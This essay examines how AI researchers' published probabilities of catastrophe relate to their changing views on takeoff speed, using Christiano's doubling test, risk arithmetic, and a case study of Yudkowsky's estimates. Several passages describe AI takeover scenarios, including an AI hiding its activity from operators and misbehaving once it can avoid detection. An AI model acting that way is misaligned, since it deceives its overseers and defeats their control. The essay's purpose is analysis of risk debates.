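# How researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe moved as their views on takeoff speed changed

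## Takeoff speed, catastrophe estimates and how to compare them

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might do serious harm and how to prevent it, have argued for well over a decade about how long this transition will take, with answers ranging from minutes to decades. Many of them have also published a probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, informally called p(doom).

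Takeoff speed affects danger because a very fast takeoff leaves little time to notice that something is wrong. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* observes that people in the field have generally considered a slow takeoff safer. Some of them later changed their minds about speed, which makes it possible to check whether their probabilities of catastrophe changed too. If speed was a large part of why someone worried, their estimate should have changed with their view of speed, unless something else changed as well. Checking this takes more than comparing the numbers, because researchers have meant different things by "fast" and very different things by "catastrophe".

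### Speed, discontinuity and timelines

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, defined the speed of takeoff as the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. As an alternative endpoint, they offered a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. They called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months, and slow if it took years or decades. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises a different scheme from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). In that scheme, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

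Later debate mostly used two terms, fast and slow takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, usually with few large economic effects beforehand. A slow, or gradual, takeoff lasts years, and AI starts changing the economy before it is better than people at everything. Even a slow takeoff can be very quick compared with the industrial revolution.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whose definition appears in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, used "discontinuity" for an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Grace measured the size of the jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. Progress can be steep without any such jump. An ability that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year without leaving its trend. The AI safety researcher Max Harms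 makes this point in *Contra Collier on IABIED* about AI 2027, a well-known scenario that extends what its authors took to be the existing trajectory of AI and arrives at an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI (older debates called it "FOOM"). Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends partly on which stretch of history one extends. Someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century, for example, would have got the nineteenth badly wrong.

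Timelines are views on when a given level of AI will arrive. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes them from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after transformative AI arrives. Shorter timelines can go with a slower takeoff. For example, one person might expect human-level AI in 2029 and ten more years before anything far beyond it, while another might expect human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence the same week.

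The term "slow takeoff" has confused readers. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* is a complaint from a reader who long assumed that the term meant more calendar time, when those using it often meant a smooth curve. A smooth takeoff might even finish sooner, since AI would be helping to build more AI throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the two curves on a graph. If both reach the top on the same date, the "slow" curve is higher at every point before then, because it has been climbing for years while the "fast" one was still flat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known advocate of the fast view, rejected the assumption of a shared date in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He objected that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed, but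 depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales.

Timelines also affect risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that having more years before the critical period lets people build up resources and understand the problem better. If a researcher shifts from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a slow one, and over the same years comes to expect AI much sooner, the two changes may push their risk estimate in opposite directions.

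### The one-year and four-year doubling test

Paul Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In 2018 he proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require deciding when an AI counts as "human-level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Christiano used output as an indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones.

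An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a year grows 100%. At 3% a year, the world economy needs about 23 years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff therefore involves world growth several times faster than anyone now alive has seen.

AI Impacts looked for historical precedents for a fast takeoff by generalising the test to ask whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. Its researchers found two apparent cases in estimates of gross world product, and the industrial revolution was not one of them. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without having doubled before in as few as 24,000, though records for that period are sparse. This older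 case roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

The test is more precise than most of the vocabulary, but it classifies some cases oddly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose the ordinary part grows at 3% a year and the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output. If the AI part triples every year, output doubles over four years before it doubles over one, and the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the one-year doubling comes first and the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI part has by then been growing at a steady rate for about four and a half years.

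A world in which output never doubles within a single year doesn't fit neatly into either slow or fast takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff", and someone can believe in it while still expecting very capable computers. Yudkowsky had a different difficulty with the test. In his debate with Christiano, he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone died, quite suddenly. That counts as fast takeoff only if the AI's subsequent conversion of the solar system counts as economic output.

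Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled takeoff in terms of computing power, defined takeoff by what AI could do rather than by economic output. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, even if firms are slow to adopt it. Assuming fully general AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about 10% to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten, but called these numbers "very much in flux". Davidson's probability of a "fast takeoff" is therefore about 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on whether "fast" means under three months, one year or three years.

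### Why speed was thought to matter

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the early case for preferring a slow takeoff. They argued that safety work is harder because nobody knows what form advanced AI will finally take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to observe the kind of AI they were worried about, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread, and they imagined AI safety getting as much public support as climate change or more, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before.

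Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to leave several AI projects competing, because developers would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. No single failure would then decide the outcome, and no single system could behave well only until it was strong enough to take over. They thought having many projects brought these advantages, but did not think it was clearly better overall than having one.

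They advised researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, because so little safety work would get done in those scenarios that each extra piece would matter more. A person could follow that advice while thinking a fast takeoff unlikely, so what someone worked on in 2015 is poor evidence of how fast they expected takeoff to be.

The more recent version of the argument is mainly about correcting mistakes. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, thinks the step from AI that can automate AI research to true superintelligence might take only months or years, but he sees no good argument for a sharp leap in between. People would encounter a series of systems, each a little more capable than the last, and could use each generation to help align the next. Much of this reasoning depends on progress being smooth enough to produce those intermediate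 systems, but duration also matters because people need time to use them.

The two sides disagree most about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Harms wrote *Contra Collier on IABIED* in response to critic Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. Collier held that if progress is continuous, humanity gets more than one shot. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers can apply a great deal of what they learned from building earlier spacecraft, but if the one attempt at deflection fails, everybody dies. An AI that tries to take over and is too weak to succeed gives its developers some useful information, but not practice with an AI strong enough to succeed. Christiano, also quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, accepts that there is only one critical try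 but denies that this stops people from learning from earlier experiments and failures. Put that way, they disagree about how much practice is worth, and gradual progress does not settle the question for either of them.

A slow takeoff may also bring dangers of its own. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that gradual adoption would more likely than not lead people to dismiss warnings as alarmist, since each year without a disaster looks like evidence of safety. A society that depends on AI will be reluctant to scale it back. An obvious threshold, such as the first atomic bomb test, prompts someone to calculate the risk beforehand, but researchers taking many small steps may not evaluate each one. Small risks also add up, so twenty independent steps that each have a 3% chance of disaster have a combined chance of about 46%. The essay still concludes that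 slow takeoff is safer overall. In *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?*, Forethought's researchers expect AI that spreads through the economy before an intelligence explosion to help governments decide well but also to put biological weapons within reach of more people. They think the benefits outweigh the harms.

*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is gloomier. It assumes that people roughly align or control AI at first, that defences make runaway growth harder, and even that Earth is set aside as a protected zone. Its moderately confident guess is still that ordinary humans die out within a few decades, as AIs and uploaded minds run an economy too fast and strange for humans to take part in. Someone persuaded by this has little reason to find a gradual takeoff reassuring.

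### What a published probability covers

"Catastrophe" can mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims control the world, whether or not people die. It can also mean human extinction, or an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These outcomes have different probabilities, but people have published estimates of all three as "p(doom)".

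In 2023 Christiano answered several versions of the question at once, and his answers, set out in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, show how far apart the estimates can be. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with 15 points for takeover by AI that humans build and 7 for takeover by smarter AI that those systems go on to build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points for deaths through takeover and 9 for deaths through other routes, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. Subtracting the 22 points for takeover and the 9 for other deaths leaves 15 for all other ways of going wrong.

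A journalist could truthfully report Christiano's estimate as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. If one article quoted 15% and a later one quoted 46%, a reader would conclude that his estimate had tripled.

Deadlines also make estimates harder to compare. On *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, a question by the Metaculus user WilliamKiely (2020), forecasters at one point gave a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. The forecast stood at 57% on a related question, with no date in its wording, about whether a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling. The two groups of forecasters were not the same, but a single person holding both views would have to place at least 14 of those 57 percentage points after 2050. For catastrophe estimates, the effect of a deadline also depends on takeoff speed. If humans die out over several decades after a smooth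 takeoff, the deaths may fall outside a ten-year window. A researcher who comes to expect a slower takeoff could then report a lower chance of mass death within ten years while remaining just as pessimistic about the eventual outcome.

Estimates also differ in what they assume about prevention. Christiano's figures assumed that people would make realistic efforts to avoid disaster. When asked, Christiano raised the 15% to about 50% for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, and to perhaps 80–90% if that neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, but doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation. These higher figures are conditional estimates, meaning they give the probability of catastrophe under a particular assumption. Comparing one person's conditional estimate with another's overall estimate can make the two appear to disagree when they don't.

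Some people also give two estimates for the same event. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives an "inside view" estimate of 42.22%, based on Robins's own reasoning, and a final estimate of 17.42% after lowering it to account for other considerations.

Christiano asked readers to treat his 2023 numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, normally without any new evidence. A ten-point change between two interviews may therefore not reflect a change of view. A comparison over time means little unless both estimates concern the same event, with the same deadline and the same assumptions about prevention, and differ by more than the person's answers would vary within a week.

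### The arithmetic

A premise, in this setting, is a claim that an estimate of risk rests on, such as how fast takeoff will be, how hard alignment is or how well institutions will respond. For takeoff speed the connection to the total is simple enough to write down:

risk = P(fast) × risk if fast + P(slow) × risk if slow

P(fast) and P(slow) are the credences in each kind of takeoff, and they add up to one if a takeoff of some kind is certain. (Anyone who takes "no takeoff" seriously needs a third branch, or should read the whole formula as conditional on a takeoff happening.)

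Suppose a person thinks a fast takeoff is 70% likely, and that catastrophe is 60% likely if takeoff is fast and 20% likely if it is slow. Their overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If they then lower their probability of a fast takeoff to 20% but keep both conditional estimates, the overall estimate falls to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%. If they had instead thought catastrophe 48% likely at either speed, their overall estimate would have stayed at 48%.

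When only speed is in question, the change in the total equals the change in P(fast) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional risks. In the example, that is 50 points times 0.4, which gives the 20-point fall. The arguments about warning time and learning from weaker systems were about the size of this gap. Christiano and MacAskill have reasons for thinking it substantial, while Harms has reasons for thinking it modest. If the conditional risks were 60% and 50%, the same 50-point change in P(fast) would move the total only from 57% to 52%, which is well within the day-to-day variation that Christiano described.

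| What changes | P(fast) | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Speed only | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |
| Speed only, with equal risks | 70%, then 20% | 48% | 48% | 48% both times |
| Speed, and the slow branch looks worse | 20% | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Speed, but the person repeats the old total | 20% | 60% | 20% | 48% stated, 28% implied |

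The gap between a person's risk estimates for a fast and a slow takeoff cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so changing their probability of a fast takeoff cannot change their overall risk estimate by a larger number of points. If that probability falls by 10 points and their overall estimate falls by 30, at least 20 of those points came from something else, even if they attribute the whole drop to takeoff speed.

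The formula also limits how a person can offset a change in their view of takeoff speed. In the example, once P(fast) is down to 20%, even treating catastrophe as certain in a fast takeoff would raise the total only to 36%. To get back to 48%, the person has to raise their estimate of the risk from slow takeoffs. A researcher who moved strongly towards slow takeoff but kept a high total through some offsetting change should therefore have an account of how gradual takeoffs go wrong, which readers can look for.

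When a researcher's views on takeoff speed and on the risk within each branch change together, there may be no single answer to how much of the movement in their estimate was due to speed. Suppose P(fast) falls from 70% to 20% while the risk on the slow branch rises from 20% to 45% and the risk on the fast branch stays at 60%. The change in speed lowers the estimate in either order, by 20 points if it is counted first but only 7.5 if it is counted second, because by then the risks on the two branches are closer together.

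Dividing takeoffs into fast and slow is also a simplification, because "slow" covers everything from eighteen months to thirty years. Someone who used to expect a takeoff of a week and now expects one of eighteen months has switched from fast to slow, but may reasonably think that eighteen months is hardly safer. It would be much more surprising for someone who now expects three decades to think the same of thirty years. Two people, or one person at different times, can therefore assign different risks to a slow takeoff simply because they picture different lengths of time.

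### Three patterns, and what a fixed number can mean

A researcher's estimates can follow one of three patterns. In the first, the researcher came to think a fast takeoff less likely and so lowered their overall estimate of catastrophe, or came to think it more likely and so raised the estimate. In the second, the estimate changed mostly or entirely for reasons other than takeoff speed. In the third, the researcher's view on speed changed but the estimate did not.

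When a researcher's estimate of catastrophe risk falls after they change their mind about takeoff speed, the change of mind may not be the cause. Alignment research may have gone better than expected in the same years, or governments may have started to pay attention. The best evidence that the change of mind lowered the estimate is a statement the researcher made at about that time linking the two. If their risk estimates for each takeoff speed are known, a drop of the size the formula gives is further evidence.

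Robins's estimate is an unusually clear example of one that moved for reasons other than takeoff speed. It rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a little over a year. Robins had become somewhat more worried about several of the individual claims in the argument for doom, but says this explains only a modest part of the increase. Most of it came from dropping an adjustment method that had reduced the inside-view estimate by more than a factor of ten, and that Robins now considers completely wrong. A reader who saw only the two totals might wrongly attribute the rise to some alarming development in AI.

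Catastrophe estimates that stay the same when a researcher's view of takeoff speed changes are the hardest to interpret, because they have at least three possible explanations. The researcher may think fast and slow takeoff are about equally dangerous, in which case the estimate should stay the same. Another change in their views may have offset the first, such as a growing belief that alignment is harder or that companies will race. Or they may have failed to update, keeping out of habit an estimate that depended on their old view of takeoff speed. The published figures look identical in all three cases, and an observer who already thinks the researcher unreasonable will be inclined to assume habit.

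Estimates of the risk conditional on fast and slow takeoff would help separate these explanations, ideally from both before and after the person changed their mind about speed. Someone who has said from early on that the risk is about the same at either speed has no reason to change their overall estimate. If they said so only after losing the argument about speed, the claim may well be sincere, but it is weaker evidence about the basis for their original estimate. If another concern offset the change, there should be dated evidence of it, such as a post or interview from that period in which the person becomes more pessimistic about alignment, timelines or institutions, preferably without being asked about their overall estimate. The added pessimism also has to be large enough to offset the change, and it has to apply to slow takeoffs.

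To show that a researcher failed to update, one would need an earlier statement that fast takeoff was a main reason for their high estimate, a clear later change of mind about speed, an unchanged total for the same event afterwards, and no sign of an offset where one would expect to find it. The standard has to be this demanding because most researchers never wrote down their numbers for each branch, and they may have made an offset without mentioning it.

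*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes a team's published tree of the ways AI might lead to catastrophe. Users enter their own probability for each path and see how sensitive their total is to each assumption. If researchers had been filling in something like it since 2014, we could see whether their estimates depended mainly on takeoff speed. For most of them, the evidence is instead essays, interviews and forum comments, produced for other purposes and often years apart.

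## Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has argued for a fast takeoff for longer than almost anyone else, and his estimate of catastrophe is among the highest in the field. That estimate rose from about even odds in the early 2010s to near-certainty by 2022. His view of takeoff speed changed much less over those years, so it is a poor explanation for the rise. People who know his writing well disagree about whether his case for danger ever depended on speed.

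### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts along with a transcript of a live debate from June 2011.

Yudkowsky expected a small team to find a few deep insights into how intelligence works and write a program that could reprogram itself. Each version would be better at making the next. In 2011 he called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed, and guessed that it needed about ten more major insights. He thought the human brain could not be very complicated, because the human genome is about 750 megabytes and most of that is junk. He also argued that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, because chimpanzees have almost the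 same brain areas as people but play no part in the economy.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, illustrated the feedback loop with two equations. If a fixed intelligence works on a problem at a constant rate m, progress after time t is y = mt. If the system is improving itself, the rate depends on the progress already made, so dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). He compared the first case to holding a bond and the second to reinvesting its returns in more bonds. He thought a self-improving system would either slow to a halt or explode. Growth at a pace people could follow would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he considered unlikely.

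One reader objected that the equation doesn't support this conclusion. The constant m can take any value, so the possible speeds form a continuous range with no line between slow and fast. Another pointed out that humans would do all the early work on the AI and would keep making its parts for some time, which ties its early growth to human speeds. Yudkowsky's better argument was about timescales. A computer core running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and somewhat under 10^19 in a century. He called that range a narrow window and saw no particular reason for an AI's growth to land inside it, but human involvement is a reason, at least for the early stages.

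Hanson mainly doubted that one project could do this alone. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help them build better computer tools. In 1968 they showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later they lost most of their funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He thought the same was true of minds, whose power he attributed mostly to accumulated knowledge and skills rather than architecture. He compared a better architecture to a better street plan, which would not help a new city in the desert draw many people away from New York. He thought machines would somehow have to acquire the knowledge and skills that people already had.

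Hanson calculated that an AI growing from insignificance to world domination in a week would need about sixty doublings, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky said this wasn't quite his view. He expected that it would take some years to bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by a factor of a hundred to a million, develop nanotechnology, and grow further. Hanson still thought there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right, and was happy for people to work on that possibility.

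Near the end of the debate, on 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that "the core argument does not require one-week speed" and would still hold for a two-year takeoff, which is longer than most people's idea of a fast one. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would still belong to a single project, and that keeping something secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. This exchange matters a great deal for the later argument about his estimates, because it shows that his case could survive a slower takeoff as long as one project could pull ahead without anyone stopping it.

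### What deep learning did to the 2008 picture

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk and governance, argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's 2008 picture has aged badly. He says Yudkowsky was thinking of AI as something close to ordinary programming, in which progress comes from writing cleverer code. Developers now train their systems on data, and recent progress has taken huge amounts of data and computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less of both than a human does, and suspected that a midsize computer cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. But he also mentioned that the AI might later draw on "a huge pool of e-data".

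Hanson came closer on this point, since language models get much of their ability from text that people wrote, which is one way of moving the contents of human heads into machines. But he also admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge by entering it piece by piece, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Yudkowsky had objected at the time that intelligence is about being able to learn many things rather than already knowing them. The success of general learning methods fits his side of that disagreement.

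By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had supported his views overall. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he cites AlphaGo (the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016), the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as refutations of Hanson's expectation of smooth, specialised progress. He told Christiano that 2015–2020 had gone further in his direction than he had predicted, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". He was admitting that he had been too moderate, which Garfinkel would not recognise as an error.

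AlphaGo is weaker evidence for sudden jumps in AI progress than Yudkowsky suggests. He says it broke the trend in Go performance with little new technology compared with earlier AI. Christiano says individual programmers had been setting the standard in computer Go until a large laboratory took an interest, and that even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. If he's right, AlphaGo shows what can happen when a lot of money arrives in a neglected area, and it's a poor guide to the last steps towards general AI, which many companies will already be spending heavily to reach.

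Yudkowsky also changed his account of how a takeoff would work. In one scenario he sketched in 2021, somebody assembles the components of general intelligence, then makes the resulting mind a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI. It thinks some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster than a human would, and designs a smarter successor. He kept the feedback loop from 2008, but computing power, which he had expected the AI to use sparingly, now helps drive the growth. This makes the takeoff harder to hide. A team in a basement might keep a two-year project quiet, but a company buying hundreds of thousands of chips would struggle to. Yudkowsky had relied on secrecy in 2008 when he said that two years would be fast enough.

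### The 2021 exchange with Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff speeds and then debated him directly. Christiano had argued that before there was an extremely powerful AI, a slightly worse one would already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

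Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 more to split, the reaction dies away, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction keeps growing. This tiny difference produces a huge change in the reactor's output, and he expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold. He also gave an example that doesn't require self-improvement. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would behave itself because it would expect to get caught, while one that could hide everything would misbehave. Even if the ability to hide improved smoothly, the operators would see a sudden change in behaviour.

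Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay normal until the end, partly because of his view of AI and partly because he thought regulation and slow institutions would keep most useful AI out of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. Christiano said he mainly learned from the conversation that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even though he thought someone might do so with an AI that could end the world. This made it hard to find anything to bet on. Christiano complained that if the two views predicted the same things until shortly before the end, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that events had proved him right.

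Christiano expected that by the time AI became dangerous, the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and would probably be earning trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The next day he was less definite. He could imagine general AI coming out of a field that had already made people rich and had dozens of competitors, or even, a bit less easily, out of the middle of a gold rush. AI companies and their suppliers now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Revenue has not reached the trillions, so Christiano's prediction hasn't fully come true, but the industry looks much more like the one he expected than like the obscure prototype Yudkowsky thought more likely.

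Yudkowsky did not think people would be safer if he was wrong about takeoff speed. He once imagined crude AI helping to double the world economy over four years before truly general AI arrived, and concluded that "everyone still dies". He said the same about the gold rush. He also thought it made little difference whether a mediocre self-improver existed for an hour or a month before a great one.

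Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that a gradual takeoff would leave people time to prepare, but Yudkowsky doubted that they would use it well. He pointed to Covid, and to how little rich countries were doing to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly got their own doses. If an early AI learned to avoid behaviour its operators disliked, he expected them to be pleased. Even if they became alarmed and tried to align it, he expected them to fail, and if they then held back, he expected somebody else to go ahead.

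This gives at least a thin outline of how a gradual takeoff could end in disaster. Yudkowsky said he still expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" in the gold-rush scenario, the one that has come closest to happening, and that he could perhaps explain why when the discussion resumed.

### The estimates

Yudkowsky has rarely attached numbers to his views. He apparently once gave humanity at most a 30% chance, which would put the risk at 70% or more. Garfinkel quotes him as recalling that in the early 2010s his probability of doom was "around the 50% range". That recollection is weaker evidence than a figure written down at the time.

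In March 2016, Yudkowsky argued about AI with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked why people who worry about one particular disaster find it so much more compelling than all the others. Yudkowsky (2016) replied with a list of claims about AI and asked which of them Caplan rejected. Caplan (2016) mainly rejected the claim about rapid gains in capability, and complained that Yudkowsky hadn't given an unconditional probability with a date. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities mattered but still gave none for catastrophe. On dates, he said only that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years.

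However, he said in the original list that the default outcome was the destruction of everything humanity might reach or become, and that avoiding it "wouldn't be extremely surprising", although he would have to learn some new fact first. Somebody who thought doom 99% likely would be extremely surprised to avoid it. The remark fits the 50% he later remembered much better than near-certainty, and suggests that much of the rise came after March 2016.

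By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that the best humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity", and Garfinkel describes him as believing there is a virtually 100% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. He has remained about as pessimistic since, including in his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

| Period | Takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | One project's AI improves itself; two years would be fast enough | A badly designed AI is the default; no number |
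| Early 2010s | "A brain in a box in a basement" (2011) | About 50%, as he later recalled |
| 2016 | Rapid gains, a large lead in capability, or a mixture | Destruction is the default, but survival would not be extremely surprising |
| 2021–2022 | Normal growth and then a sudden end; gradual versions are possible | Everyone dies even in the gradual versions; close to 100% by 2022 |

### Why the estimate rose

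Yudkowsky attributes his growing pessimism partly to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015, which he says wrecked an early spirit of cooperation. He also cites the slow progress of alignment research and the opacity of modern AI, which even its developers cannot read as they would ordinary code. None of these reasons concerns how long takeoff will last.

In 2016 Yudkowsky had listed what would probably have to be true for things to go well, and his list helps explain why these developments depressed him. People would have to start talking and acting very differently about AI, or alignment would have to be much easier than it looked, or safety methods developed for weaker systems would have to work surprisingly well on superhuman ones. Or he might be wrong about morality, and a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to care about it by itself. He allowed for other surprises but did not mention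 a slow takeoff. Over the next six years he saw little sign of the first two, and he had never expected much from the others.

Takeoff speed could still have contributed indirectly. Yudkowsky thought progress in 2015–2020 was even more abrupt and general than he had expected, which might have made him more confident of a fast takeoff. But this can't account for much of the rise. Suppose, for illustration, that in the early 2010s he was 80% confident of a fast takeoff. With a total risk of 50%, he can't have put the risk of catastrophe if takeoff was fast above 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is already 50%. Becoming certain of a fast takeoff would therefore have raised his total to 62.5% at most. To reach near-certainty of catastrophe, he must also have come to think fast takeoffs were much deadlier.

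The 2008 debate shows why he could once have thought a fast takeoff survivable. He expected disaster by default, but he also described a "desired case" in which careful researchers build a self-improving AI that keeps the right values through every change it makes to itself. A fast takeoff would then put a benevolent AI in a position to make the world much better. As he lost hope that anyone would work out how to build such an AI in time, he came to see a fast takeoff as almost certainly fatal.

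Someone who gives slow takeoff at least a 20% chance can put the total probability of catastrophe at 99% only if they expect at least 95% of slow takeoffs to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky's 2021 statements to Christiano are consistent with a figure that high. His estimate therefore belongs with those that changed for reasons other than takeoff speed. His two-year remark from 2008 is evidence that he already thought speed made little difference to the risk, and didn't adopt that view after losing an argument about speed.

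### The Turing test remark

In a 2016 comment under Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky said what would count against his view of takeoff. He would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it was still going on two years after an AI passed a no-holds-barred Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The test would have to cover every human ability that can be tested in an hour's conversation. He added that an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human.

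This test is much harder than the casual chats in which AI models have already fooled people, because the judge can spend an hour looking for any weakness, including with puzzles that humans find easy and machines find hard. For the two years to be up by December 2026, an AI would have had to pass by December 2024, and the models of that time were not good enough. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of early 2025, scored 3% on a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The average person scored about 60%. A judge could have typed a few of these puzzles into the conversation and quickly identified the machine.

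Later models have improved greatly on these puzzles. It's now uncertain whether a leading model, trained to imitate human slowness and mistakes as well as human abilities, would pass an hour-long test with an expert judge. But even if one could pass today, Yudkowsky's two years would run until December 2028, so his condition has not been met.

He also made a stronger claim, that he would be pretty shocked if AI reached that point at all before the end of the world. This claim is already in more doubt, because AI has come a long way towards that point while ordinary life continues, and an AI that reached it tomorrow would immediately prove him wrong. That would mainly count against his view of takeoff, though. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI to transform the world whether or not it was aligned, so another two years of ordinary life would show that the transformation was slower than he thought,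 but not that it would end well.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Garfinkel wrote the 2022 post because many people seemed to be adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty on trust. He collected predictions that he thought were dramatic and overconfident, and acknowledged that he had chosen unflattering ones. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team would build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky had been about twenty at the time and had long since disowned everything he wrote in those years.

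Garfinkel's more important criticism is that the classic case for AI risk relied on sudden takeoff as a central premise, and arguably the central one. Proponents often began by arguing that takeoff would probably be fast and would give one AI an overwhelming advantage, then based the rest of the case on that. Many researchers later stopped finding the arguments for sudden takeoff convincing. Garfinkel says that if the premise had never been well supported, a probability of catastrophe of around 50% wasn't justified at the time, even if someone could make a good argument for AI risk without it.

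One commenter replied that the classic arguments needed only a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years. The commenter saw little difference between a week and a year, because either was short enough to make doom likely. Yudkowsky's statements support much of this. He said in 2008 that a two-year takeoff would be enough, and in 2016 he told Caplan that AI might improve very rapidly, become far more capable than people, or do some mixture of the two. Garfinkel is right that many presentations of the arguments put speed first, but Yudkowsky's argument did not rely on a takeoff of days or weeks.

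The classic arguments are harder to defend if takeoff lasts ten years. The same commenter accepted that things would look very different if AI spent five or more years at around human level, and that even one year would allow some precautions that a week would not. Yudkowsky's two-year version also assumed that a single project could keep its lead and its secrets. If takeoff instead lasts several years, in public and among rival companies, the classic arguments need extra premises, such as the claim that nobody will manage to align these systems or slow the race. Garfinkel's criticism is stronger against the assumption of one dominant project than against the assumption of a fast takeoff.

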